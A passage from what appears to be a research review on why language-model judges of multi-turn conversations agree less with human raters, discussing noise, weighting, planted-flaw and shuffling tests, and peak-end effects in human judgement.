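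All three judges make the same wrong choice, but they need different remedies. The judge in the second row already accounts for the almonds, so reminding it of the allergy wouldn't help. It needs to give slightly more weight to the last reply, since B wins once that weight rises from a fifth of the verdict to more than a quarter. The judge in the last row already has the right weights and needs only the reminder. The judge in the third row needs both, because it would still score A higher with the reminder alone (2.4 to 2.2) or with the user's weights alone (3.0 to 2.5).

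Now suppose the guest with the allergy has cancelled and the user hasn't mentioned it. The almonds no longer matter, so the user prefers A by 3.0 to 2.5. A judge that read the transcript perfectly and used the user's weights would wrongly choose B.

The example also shows how differences in weighting can look like noise. A rater who gives the last reply 20% of the weight prefers A, while one who gives it 30% prefers B. Neither has made a mistake, and each may be consistent, but a researcher who pools their choices will see only that they disagree.

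### What each explanation predicts

Four tests can help tell the explanations apart:

| Test | Tracking | Weighting and information | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question about turns and conversations, allowing for noise in the human ratings | The gap remains and grows with length | The gap remains for overall verdicts but shrinks for narrow questions | The gap disappears |
| Shuffle the turns | Judges can't tell what is wrong, and their scores barely change | Judges notice the disorder but penalise it more or less than people do | Judges' scores change about as much as people's average scores |
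| Compare judges with participants and with onlookers | Judges miss the same faults whoever provides the ratings | Judges agree better with onlookers, especially on whole conversations | Agreement depends on how reliable each group's ratings are |
| Improve the judging procedure | A running list of claims and constraints helps | Weights fitted to people's verdicts help, as do facts about the user | Changing the judge helps little, but more raters and clearer questions help |

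In the shuffling test, researchers should also ask the judge what is wrong, because a judge that averages the turns may detect that they are out of order and still give the same score. Stable scores aren't necessarily a good sign. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a valid judge must change its verdict when an edit changes the relevant quality and keep it when the edit doesn't. The judges in that study were much better at keeping their verdicts than at changing them.

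Comparing judges with participants is difficult for a different reason. Each conversation has only one user, so no second participant's rating can show how much of the disagreement is noise. Onlookers' ratings are easier to check because several people can rate the same conversation, but onlookers may lack the same information the judge lacks. In *GAUGE* (2026), satisfaction ratings from the judge, Opus 4.8, correlated at 0.85 with those from human onlookers, about as well as the onlookers' ratings correlated with each other. But the assistant had failed at its task in about 57% of the conversations rated satisfactory, the same share as in the whole sample.

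A better procedure may also work in one setting and not in another. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, told language models how much weight the European Court of Human Rights had given to different features of its cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between GPT-5.4-nano's weights and the court's rose from −0.21 to 0.70. When they tried the same with a bank's credit decisions, the models' weights stayed far from the bank's. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer written criteria made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. Researchers therefore can't use agreement among model judges to tell whether a new procedure has closed the gap.

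## Does the gap remain when the measurements are comparable?

InterMT's judges had an average correlation with people of 0.21 on single turns and 0.15 on whole conversations. The measurement explanation is that judges may be equally good at both, but people's ratings of conversations are noisier, which lowers the correlation. To explain the gap, the noise in InterMT's conversation ratings would have to be much greater than the annotators' agreement with each other suggests. A more serious measurement problem seems to be that researchers usually ask different questions about turns and conversations. The choice of question seems to affect agreement more than the amount of text does.

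### Correcting for noise

Statisticians use the correction for attenuation to estimate what a correlation would be without random error:

r_corrected = r_observed / √(rel_H × rel_J)

Here rel_H is the reliability of the human ratings and rel_J is the reliability of the judge's ratings. With an observed correlation of 0.15 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.15 / √0.48, or about 0.22.

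The correction rarely turns a poor correlation into a good one. If the two reliabilities were equal, they would have to be as low as 0.19 to raise a correlation of 0.15 to 0.8. The correction also increases the standard error by the same factor as the correlation, from 0.06 to 0.09 in this example. It adjusts only for random error, so it doesn't help when a judge always overlooks the same kind of mistake.

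The formula can also convert a fall in correlation into the fall in reliability that would explain it. If noise in the human ratings alone lowered InterMT's correlation from 0.21 to 0.15, the conversation ratings must have been about half as reliable as the turn ratings, because (0.15 / 0.21)² is 0.51. For the match between text and images, where the correlation fell from 0.30 to 0.15, they would have to have been a quarter as reliable.

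The annotators' agreement with each other fell only from 84.8% on turns to 82.2% on conversations. These percentages can be roughly converted to reliabilities by assuming a rate of chance agreement. If it was 50%, kappa was 0.70 for turns and 0.64 for conversations, and that much extra noise would lower a correlation of 0.21 only to 0.20. Kappa would halve only if chance agreement were about 80%, which would require nearly nine in ten human ratings to be the same score. The ratings weren't that uniform on consistent style, at least, because judges that seem to have given every conversation the same score on it matched people only 68% of the time. InterMT tested too few conversations for a precise estimate, but extra noise in the human ratings probably explains only a small part of the gap.

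### Noise and low agreement on single turns

Judges can also do badly on single turns. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* tests them on UPHELD, a dataset of conversations of about 11 messages each, written by professional script writers. Several models proposed a next message at each point, and five annotators compared each proposal with the message the writer had written. The judges' correlations with people ranged from 0.23 to 0.40 on content and from 0.15 to 0.35 on style, depending on the prompt.

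The annotators didn't agree well with each other either, with an average kappa of 0.33. If we treat that figure as their reliability, an ideal judge's correlation with one annotator would be at most about 0.57, the square root of 0.33. The judges' correlations were well below this limit.

A much simpler measure came closer to people's content ratings. It converts both messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates how similar the lists are. Its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings, so the ratings contained information that the judges missed. But this measure used the writer's message, while the paper describes its judges as working without it. The judges may have done badly because they had less information than the annotators, which is the information explanation applied to a single turn.

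Noise still had some effect. On a five-step scale, the judge matched the annotators' most common score in 34% of cases where they were most divided and 63% where all five agreed, so it missed more than a third of even the unanimous cases. For yes-or-no verdicts, the figures were about 76% and 93%.

*Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to health misinformation, found a similar pattern in 100 samples. The three annotators agreed with each other least on whether a response was grounded in the user's personal situation, and the judge also agreed with them least on that question. This could happen because the ratings were noisy or because the quality is hard for both people and models to assess.

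Agreement between judges doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with classifier-like models that return probabilities instead of text, using human ratings from seven benchmarks. On graded criteria, the two kinds agreed more with each other than with people, and the paper concludes that they make the same mistakes. But two perfect judges would also agree more with each other than with noisy human ratings. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.5, each perfect judge's correlation with them would be about 0.71, while the judges' correlation with each other would be 1.

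### What happens when ratings are averaged

A rating of a whole conversation might be expected to be more reliable than a rating of one turn, because it draws on more evidence. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings when each has reliability rel:

rel_average = k × rel / (1 + (k − 1) × rel)

If one rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of eight has a reliability of 4 / 4.5, or 0.89. The formula assumes that all eight measure the same thing, as when eight people rate the same conversation. Eight turns are different, because one may really be better than another. When turns differ in quality independently of each other, averaging cancels out the real differences between conversations along with the errors, so reliability doesn't rise at all. The result depends on how strongly good turns cluster in the same conversations:

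| Correlation between the true quality of turns in the same conversation | Reliability of the average of eight turn ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.89 |

Good turns cluster to some extent. In *ToolTurns*, each conversation contains three requests, and the best assistant completed 69.6% of requests. If success on one request were independent of success on the others, it would have completed all three in 34% of conversations. It completed all three in 39.8%, according to the judge.

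If the quality of a conversation were the average of its turns, and judges assessed every turn equally well, the judges should usually agree with people more on conversations than on turns. InterMT found the opposite, even though its annotators based their conversation scores on their turn ratings. One possible reason is that consistent errors don't average out. For example, a judge that gives nearly every conversation full marks won't agree with people more as conversations get longer. People may also weight the turns unequally or consider something that no single turn contains.

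The gap could also be purely statistical. Judges and people may agree mainly on which turn in a conversation is weakest, perhaps because later requests are harder. Averaging ratings across a conversation removes these differences between turns, so agreement could be lower for whole conversations even if no turn's rating changed.

### Judging one conversation and ranking systems

Averaging is more clearly useful for comparing systems. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) tested coding assistants that had to fix real software problems by talking to a simulated user. It combined four language models with three assistant designs to make 12 systems. Human annotators rated 30 conversations from each system, 360 in total, for naturalness and coherence on three-point scales. The weighted kappa between their ratings and those of the judge, Gemma 4 31B, was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for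 coherence.

King and Flanigan then checked whether the judge ranked the systems in the same order as people. They counted only pairs of systems whose human ratings differed significantly. For naturalness, the judge ordered all 42 such pairs correctly. For coherence, it ordered 43 of 51 correctly (84.3%), despite its moderate agreement with people on individual conversations.

Averaging helps explain this. By the Spearman–Brown formula, even if a single rating had a reliability of only 0.3, the average of 30 ratings would have a reliability of 0.93, as long as the errors were independent. The test was also easier than ranking all the systems because it left out pairs in which people saw no clear difference (15 of the 66 possible pairs for coherence).

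But averaging doesn't remove a bias for or against a particular system. People gave the highest coherence ratings to GPT-5 mini with King and Flanigan's assistant design. The judge rated it no higher than some other systems and lower than others. A developer relying on the judge to find the most coherent system could therefore have picked the wrong one, even though the judge put most pairs of systems in the right order.

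### High correlation and poor choices

Developers also use judges to choose among several answers to the same prompt, and averaging over many prompts doesn't help with that choice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this use on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which would be good by InterMT's standards.

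For each prompt, Landesberg selected the answer with the judge's highest score and calculated how much of the possible improvement this achieved:

share of possible gain = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is an average reference score. The judge achieved 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

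The correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from almost every model and others get poor ones, and the judge's scores could reflect this without showing which answer to a given prompt was best. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. From these figures, we can split the overall correlation of 0.47 into about 0.41 from differences between prompts and 0.06 from differences between answers to the same prompt, which is the only part that helps with choosing an answer.

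Ties made the choice even harder. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt got the same score in about two-thirds of pairs. If four answers have true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a judge that gives them all the same high score has to choose at random, and the expected true score of its choice is 0.74 instead of 0.90.

Direct comparison revealed some differences between answers that scoring had missed. When the judge was asked which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and its share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Among pairs where its scores had been tied but the reference scores differed, it chose correctly 78.5% of the time. The task was made easier by 500 pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful answer. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse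 than scoring.

Landesberg tested single answers and took the reference scores from an existing dataset rather than collecting new human votes, but the same arithmetic applies to conversations. InterMT calculated its correlations over material from many opening questions, whereas in its pairwise tests judges chose between items that shared an opening question. A judge could therefore correlate positively with people just by recognising which questions led to good conversations, and still do no better than chance on pairs. This may be why the gap between turns and conversations appeared in InterMT's scores but not in its pairwise choices.

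The range of quality in the sample also affects the correlation. When Landesberg included the deliberately unhelpful answers, the same judge's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82. A study could find a gap between turns and conversations for the same reason, if its turns ranged from terrible to excellent and its conversations were all fairly good. Researchers would need to match the range of quality at both levels, or at least report it, before attributing a difference in correlation to the length of the text.

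### Whether the level or the question matters more

One way to separate the two is to keep the amount of text the same and change the question. King and Flanigan did this with naturalness and coherence. *DialFork* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which an assistant departs from the procedure it should follow, asked people and a judge to rate the conversation and to identify the turn where the problem began. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* asked whether a single message was a genuine follow-up and also which of several more detailed labels fitted it. In all three, the judge's agreement with people depended on the question:

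| Study | Text | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Flanigan | Whole conversation | Naturalness (κ = 0.70) | Coherence (κ = 0.51) |
| *DialFork* | Whole conversation | Turn where the problem began (α = 0.82) | Rating (α = 0.70) |
| *Beyond the Assistant Turn* | Single turn | Genuine follow-up or not (κ = 0.69) | More detailed labels (κ = 0.48) |

The α in the table is another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The differences of 0.12 to 0.21 are substantial, though the last is less certain because its higher figure comes from a sample of hard cases and its lower one from a combined sample. In InterMT, agreement also depended on which quality was being judged. Average correlations for different qualities of a single turn ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, a much wider spread than the 0.06 gap between turns and conversations.

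*DialFork* also reports how well people agreed with each other, which was 0.89 on where the problem began but only 0.48 on the rating. The judge's agreement with people on the rating was higher, at 0.70, so its lower figure on the rating doesn't mean that it was worse than a person at rating conversations. But this test covered only 25 conversations, and the researchers had calibrated the judge on human judgements of other conversations.

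Other studies also find that judges agree with people on longer interactions nearly as well as people agree with each other. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), which tests travel assistants over several turns, the judge's average distance from the annotators' scores was close to the annotators' average distance from the median of their three scores. This comparison favours the annotators, because each annotator's own score helps determine the median.

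Specific yes-or-no questions can also bring a judge's agreement with people close to the level of agreement between people. *MSI-Bench* (2026) tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers and scores each response on two to four pass-or-fail criteria. On 458 criteria, the kappa between judge and annotators was 0.63, compared with 0.56 between annotators. The annotators could read the judge's evidence before deciding, which may have influenced them towards its verdict.

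The results from *ToolTurns* are harder to interpret. Its judge agreed with people more on whether the assistant succeeded than on the quality of the dialogue, but it assessed success separately for each request and quality over the whole conversation. The quality question was both broader and about a longer text, so the study can't show which of these lowered agreement.

Giving the judge less text can also cause mistakes. In one example from *ToolTurns*, the assistant looked up a user's cryptocurrency wallet and reported its contents correctly. The user then asked for a breakdown, but a second lookup returned nothing, and the assistant repeated the earlier figures. The judge was given only the tool results for the current request, so it judged the figures to be made up. The assistant should perhaps have pointed out that the two lookups conflicted, but the figures did come from the first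 one.

Agreement can be lower for reasons other than a vague question. King and Flanigan define naturalness as how easy the assistant is to understand and talk to, which is hardly more precise than their definition of coherence. But some unnatural conversations had obvious faults. GPT-5 sometimes repeated parts of its hidden instructions to the user, and Devstral, another of the models, often never replied. To judge coherence, the judge had to decide whether each reply followed from the previous messages and whether the replies together moved the user towards a solution. It agreed with people less on coherence, as the tracking explanation predicts, though people may also have found coherence harder to agree on. King and Flanigan don't report agreement between people, which would help distinguish these two explanations.

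People and judges can differ widely even on a fairly specific question. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared the scores that people and two judges gave to telecom customer-service calls. People and judges gave similar scores for how efficiently the assistant used its turns. But on two measures of safety, including whether the assistant avoided actions it couldn't undo, people recorded more than three times as many events as the judges. The judges also gave much higher scores for whether the assistant achieved the user's goal after mishearing something. These comparisons use overall scores, so they don't show how often a judge and a person agreed on the same call, but they suggest that judges can miss serious events even when the question is clear.

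On this evidence, the type of question predicts agreement better than whether it covers a single turn or a whole conversation. Judges tend to agree with people most when the answer is visible in a particular place and people can also agree with each other about it, and less when they have to combine many observations into a general rating. Questions about whole conversations more often require such a rating, which would produce a gap even if length made no difference.

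Length may still matter. The closest available test is InterMT's comparison of two matched qualities, where the judges' correlations with people were lower for whole conversations than for single turns. Noise in the human ratings seems too small to explain the larger of the two drops. A cleaner test would ask people and judges the same pass-or-fail question about one turn and about the whole conversation, with several human ratings of each.

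## Do judges notice order, contradiction and change across turns?

Researchers can test whether judges lose track of a conversation by damaging one on purpose and seeing whether the verdict changes. Strong recent judges usually find a contradiction or a broken instruction when prompted to look for flaws. But in another test, judges asked only which conversation was better chose scrambled ones over orderly ones every time. The explanation that judges lose track therefore fits weaker judges best. Stronger judges may be able to follow a conversation but not check it closely unless prompted to.

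### Finding one planted flaw

For *RankJudge*, Tang and colleagues created pairs of conversations about the same document, such as a machine-learning paper or a company's annual report. In one conversation of each pair, a single reply has one of seven types of flaw. The judge gets credit only if it chooses the better conversation, finds the flawed reply and names the type of flaw. With three replies per conversation, random guessing would succeed once in 42 attempts on average.

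GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately, so a judge can't find the flaw by looking for the only difference between them. Both users also give the assistant the same chance to make the mistake. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, both ask about something the document doesn't cover, but the assistant in the better conversation admits that it doesn't know. The flaws are meant to be subtle, so an assistant that contradicts itself might call something the main cause in one turn and only one of several causes in a later turn.

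Only two of the seven flaws depend on an earlier turn: contradicting a previous reply and breaking a previous instruction. A judge can usually spot the others by reading one exchange alongside the document. If judges mainly had trouble connecting turns, those two flaws should be the hardest to find. The next table shows how often each type appeared among the 34 hardest pairs, which are 5% of the 686 pairs that remained after earlier checks:

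| Flaw | Depends on an earlier turn? | Pairs | Among the hardest 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask what an ambiguous question means | Usually not | 126 | 23 (18%) |
| Buries the answer in a disorganised reply | No | 33 | 3 (9%) |
| Contradicts an earlier reply | Yes | 92 | 4 (4%) |
| Avoids the point of the question | No | 111 | 3 (3%) |
| Breaks an earlier instruction | Yes | 80 | 1 (1%) |
| Invents an answer | No | 104 | 0 |
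| Refuses a question that the document answers | No | 140 | 0 |

Contradictions and broken instructions make up 25% of all pairs but only 15% of the hardest ones. Judges had the most trouble when the assistant should have asked for clarification. Some of that difficulty probably comes from the labels, because people can disagree about whether a question is ambiguous. When Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand, they found 17 with unclear or incorrect labels, and 11 of those were clarification pairs. They removed the 34 hardest pairs from the final benchmark because labelling errors were most common among them.

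### How the judges compare

Tang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which judges compete against pairs of conversations, and a judge wins by getting all three parts right. They don't report each judge's accuracy on each part. They give the results as Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The 21 judges range from 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 762 for gpt-oss-20b, a small model with openly available weights.

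The pairs have ratings on the same scale. The median is 1525 for a missing request for clarification, and 849 for both invented answers and unnecessary refusals. From these ratings we can estimate how often a judge would get a typical pair completely right:

| Judge | Rating | Missing request for clarification | Invented answer or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
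| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

The weakest judge would do worse than random guessing on the harder flaw. This is possible because weak judges tend to label many kinds of flaw as "evasion", Tang and colleagues' term for avoiding the point of a question. Judges at the bottom of the ranking gave this answer about 42 percentage points more often than it was correct. The strongest judge chose each type of flaw at a rate within two percentage points of its true share.

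A judge can also choose the right conversation for the wrong reason. In one example based on a company's annual report, 17 of the 21 judges chose the better conversation, but four of those 17 blamed the wrong reply. One example isn't enough to tell how common the problem is, and Tang and colleagues don't give an overall rate.

In a second example, a user asks whether a training method learns certain variables, and the assistant says it can't tell, although the document contains the answer. Even gpt-oss-20b chose the better conversation and found the bad reply, but it called the flaw evasion instead of an unnecessary refusal. This mistake is less serious because the judge noticed the problem and only misnamed it. When Tang and colleagues stopped requiring the type of flaw, the ranking of judges hardly changed (Spearman correlation 0.968), so judges differ in more than how well they name flaws.

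The benchmark is probably easier than judging real conversations. The judge's prompt states that exactly one reply is bad and defines all seven types of flaw. GPT-5.5, given the correct answer, also checked the conversations and discarded pairs in which it couldn't confirm the flaw. It rejected 130 of 174 attempts at a disorganised reply, mostly because the reply was too clear. Tang and colleagues then removed pairs on which all 21 judges had the same result, including any they all got wrong. The results would therefore not include a contradiction that no current model can detect.

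Which model wrote the conversations also affected the ratings. GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge on conversations it had written but seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own conversations, up from eleventh on GPT-5.5's. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order.

Tang and colleagues don't report results by conversation length, so their benchmark can't show whether judges do worse in longer conversations.

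### Judging group chats

*Simple Agents, Biased Judges* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026) gave its judges no list of flaws to look for. It used group chats in which language models played three characters discussing topics such as recipes or an imaginary heist. Six models produced chats on ten topics. Eight graduate students compared pairs of chats and chose the more natural one, the more engaging one and the one they preferred overall. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3, judged the chats on the same criteria.

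On overall preference, judges agreed with people at a kappa of 0.11 to 0.18, while people agreed with each other at 0.29. Noise in the human choices can't fully explain the low agreement, because other people predicted those choices better than the judges did. The judges agreed with each other much more, with an average kappa of 0.68. Samanta and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, which should limit position bias.

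The judges' raw agreement with people, between 46% and 49%, was better than chance, although the study describes it as no better. People called a tie in about 21% of comparisons and the judges almost never did, even though the prompt allowed it, so a judge that chose one of the two chats at random would match people only about 40% of the time. When people did not call a tie, the judges agreed with them in roughly 58% to 62% of cases, which is still poor.

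Much of the disagreement was about GPT-5.1. The three judges chose it in 86%, 96% and 100% of its comparisons, but people chose it in only 44%. It wrote the longest messages, averaging 31 tokens (words or parts of words), while the other five models averaged between 18 and 24. Models that wrote longer messages tended to have higher win rates with all three judges, even though the judges were instructed not to be influenced by length.

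### Replacing one speaker

The judges might have preferred GPT-5.1 because its conversations were better organised or because of its style. To separate these, Samanta and colleagues ran what they call a transplant test. They took the setup for a chat among three characters, all played by Llama 3.3, and had GPT-5.1 play one of them instead, keeping the topic and character descriptions the same. If the judges' preference depended mostly on the consistency of the conversation, mixing two writing styles should not have helped.

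GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both preferred chats in which GPT-5.1 played more of the characters. On all ten topics, both judges preferred the all-GPT-5.1 chat to the mixed one, and the mixed one to the all-Llama chat.

People had no clear preference. They chose the mixed chat over the all-Llama chat in 37.5% of comparisons and the all-Llama chat in 33.3%, and called the rest ties. They chose the mixed chat and the all-GPT-5.1 chat equally often, at 38.1% each. These percentages are consistent with totals of only 24 and 21 votes, so the test could have missed a moderate human preference, though it is much less likely to have missed one as strong as the judges'.

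The transplant test shows how much a single speaker can influence a judge, but not whether the judge follows the conversation. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge they didn't establish that mixed chats were less coherent. The judges may have followed every message and still preferred the ones GPT-5.1 wrote.

### Shuffling the messages

Samanta and colleagues tested order more directly by randomly shuffling the messages in GPT-5.1's chats, so that an answer might come before its question. This kept the words and style of each message but broke the links between messages. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then compared each shuffled chat with an orderly one by Qwen 3 30B on the same topic. Both judges chose the shuffled chat on all ten topics.

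Samanta and colleagues conclude that judges rely mainly on style and don't reliably penalise broken structure. However, they compared GPT-5.1's shuffled chats with chats from Qwen, the weakest model in the study. People had preferred Qwen's chats in only 18% of comparisons, and the judges in 14% to 20%. A judge that would give GPT-5.1's original chat 9 out of 10 and Qwen's 4 could subtract four points for the disorder and still choose the shuffled chat. The result therefore shows only that any penalty for disorder was smaller than GPT-5.1's advantage over Qwen.

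People did not rate the shuffled chats either. They also disliked Qwen's chats, so some might have made the same choice. Shuffling may also harm small talk less than a conversation in which each step depends on the last. A better test would have both the judges and people compare each chat with its own shuffled version.

Samanta, Shohan and colleagues report similar results in a second paper, *Style over Substance*, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.17 for two of the same judges. The two papers probably use the same data, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. The second also reports that judges can detect extreme changes of topic, which suggests that they notice at least some problems between messages.

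### Replies that get worse or better

A judge might notice a contradiction but miss a gradual decline in quality. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) studied a training exercise in which the user negotiates with a fictional character. Human authors had written the character's 23 replies, and a version of Llama 3 wrote an alternative to each. The user's lines were the same in both versions. Each of 38 participants went through about half of the exercise, chose the better reply at every turn and later rated both versions.

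People's ratings of the model's replies fell over time relative to their ratings of the human-written ones. For overall quality, the relative fall was 0.029 points per turn on a five-point scale, or about 0.6 points over the whole exercise. But when people chose between the two replies, the share who preferred the model's showed no significant trend. That share ranged from 5% to 68% across turns, which would make a gradual decline hard to detect.

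Lu and colleagues then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge replies in three other exercises, on motivational interviewing, selling and consulting. The results followed a similar pattern:

| | People (negotiation) | Judge (three other exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the model's replies relative to human-written ones | Fell by 0.029 points per turn (p = 0.001) | Fell by 0.017 points per turn (p = 0.067) |
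| Choices between the two replies | No significant trend | No significant trend |

The judge and people look similar when we compare ratings with ratings and choices with choices. Comparing people's ratings with the judge's choices would make it seem that only people noticed a decline. The decline in the judge's ratings was not quite statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that the judge noticed the change.

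The judge also had help from six replies with human scores in its rating prompt. Without examples, its scores for the model's replies in the negotiation exercise did not correlate with people's. It also rated one reply at a time rather than a whole conversation. The researchers found the trend by comparing its scores, so the judge never had to recognise that the replies were getting worse.

In another study, a judge gave higher empathy scores later in the conversation. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had 17 models talk to simulated users for up to ten turns, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every reply for empathy, among other qualities. For 16 of the 17 models, empathy scores were higher from the third turn onwards than in the first two turns, by an average of about 0.46 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

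Part of this increase may come from the judge. In a pilot study, five people rated 59 replies from ten of the conversations. The judge's empathy scores were 0.18 points higher than people's in early turns and 0.50 points higher in late turns. That 0.32-point change is large compared with the average increase of 0.46. A judge with this bias could hide a decline in the quality of later replies.

The pilot is too small for a precise estimate, especially because replies from the same conversation are not independent. The annotators could also see the judge's scores while rating, which may have pulled their own scores closer to the judge's. If so, the judge's real bias is probably larger than the study measured.

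The judge did detect a decline in one model, GPT-5.5. Its empathy scores were about 0.6 points lower in late turns than in early ones with one set of simulated users and 0.4 points lower with the other. Gong and colleagues inspected the conversations and found that the model's later replies were worse.

### Whether the judges knew what to look for

Gemini 3 Flash was a judge in both the planted-flaw test and the shuffling test. It ranked third of the 21 judges at finding flaws, but it chose the shuffled chat every time. A likely reason is the difference in instructions. Tang and colleagues told it that one reply was bad and that contradicting an earlier turn counted as a flaw. Samanta and colleagues asked which chat sounded more natural, which was more engaging and which group it would rather keep talking to. A judge can answer those questions without checking whether each message follows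 from the one before.

This comparison suggests that judges don't always use an ability they have, but it isn't conclusive because the conversations were also very different. A direct test would give the same judge the same damaged conversation twice, asking once about overall preference and once about contradictions or order.

The wording of the question can't explain every failure. InterMT's written criteria also covered contradictions, but when its judges gave scores, they still did worse on context for whole conversations than for single turns. InterMT's judges were older models and may have been worse at the task. Among the more recent models in Tang and colleagues' study, the weakest judges also often failed, even though they were given definitions of the flaws.

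Tang and colleagues tried giving Claude Opus 4.7 more detailed instructions in four new prompts, including one that required it to report whether the flawed reply conflicted with anything the assistant had said earlier. None of them made it as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 were with the original prompt. The original prompt already defined the flaws, so this shows only that more detail may add little once a judge has been told what to look for.

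Tang and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.7 reasons too briefly, because it can adjust how much it reasons. It averaged 549 tokens per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better results, though, since many judges in the middle of the ranking used 7,000 to 10,000 tokens.

A judge that finds a flaw also has to decide how much it matters. When the judges in *RankJudge* scored one conversation at a time from 1 to 10, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the flawed conversations over four points lower on average than the good ones, while the difference was less than one point for the three weakest judges. But the prompt specified a 10 for a flawless conversation and a 4 to 6 for one with a single moderate flaw. The correct answers also came from the instructions for creating the flaws, so the test can't show whether people would mind one bad reply as much.

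## What people weigh when they judge a whole conversation

In studies of search sessions and chats, people's overall ratings tend to follow the last part more closely than the first. This uneven weighting can explain the gap between judges and people only if judges use different weights, and the clearest evidence that they do comes from single replies. What only the participant knows seems to explain less of the gap than one might expect, because onlookers who lack that knowledge also do much better than judges.

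### The worst moment and the end

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had people hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15 °C, which still hurt, but less. A significant majority then chose to repeat the long trial, although it added 30 seconds of pain.

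Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the length of an unpleasant experience has little effect on how people judge it afterward, which psychologists call duration neglect. They also cited evidence that the worst and final moments often dominate the overall judgment, later called the peak-end rule. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern in patients' memories of painful medical procedures.

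The preference for the long trial in the cold-water experiment is evidence against the idea that people add up discomfort, but it is consistent with averaging. Suppose the discomfort is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and averages 6 for the next 30 seconds. Someone who adds up the discomfort of every second should choose the short trial, which totals 480 compared with 660 for the long one. Someone who averages it should choose the long trial, which averages 7.3 compared with 8.0 for the short one. The peak-end rule also predicts choosing the long trial.

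If people judge conversations by the peak-end rule, the weighted sum used earlier to compare the explanations can't fully represent their verdicts. It can give extra weight to the last turn, but not to the worst one, which may come anywhere in the conversation.

### Satisfaction with search sessions

A search session resembles a conversation because the user often needs several queries to reach one goal. Jiang and Allan (2016), in *Correlation Between System and User Metrics in a Session*, analysed 80 sessions from 20 people, who each spent about ten minutes on each of four tasks. The sessions averaged 4.9 queries. Jiang and Allan scored the results of each query by how relevant they were and how near the top the relevant ones appeared. They then compared these scores with the users' own ratings of how well they had done and how difficult the task was:

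| Quality of the results | Correlation with self-rated performance | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Last query | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| Average of all queries | 0.35 | −0.33 |
| Worst query | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| Best query | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| First query | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| Sum of all queries | −0.02 | 0.09 |

The last and worst queries predicted the ratings better than the first and best ones, as the peak-end rule suggests. But the simple average predicted self-rated performance about as well. Each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so 80 sessions are too few to tell which of the top three predictors is best. A judge that averaged the turns would have lost little accuracy here, which counts against the idea that wrong weights cause a large gap.

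Users who sent more queries rated their performance lower, with a correlation of −0.26. This may be because extra queries take effort, or because difficult tasks need more of them. The correlation also helps explain why the sum did so badly, since the sum rises with every query.

The last query may predict satisfaction because users remember it best. Another possible reason is that users tend to stop searching when they have found what they need or given up, so the last query reflects how the search turned out.

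Other research on search supports the importance of the end of a session. The laboratory study *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) found that satisfaction with a session correlated most with the last query. Satisfaction with one query also depended on the other queries in the session. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) found that, among the measures compared, those that account for this recency effect correlated most strongly with user satisfaction.

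Some older measures instead give later queries less weight, on the grounds that rewriting a query takes effort. When Jiang and Allan removed this discount from two of them, the correlations with users' ratings changed by no more than 0.02, so even a questionable choice of weights can make little difference.

### Chats of a fixed length

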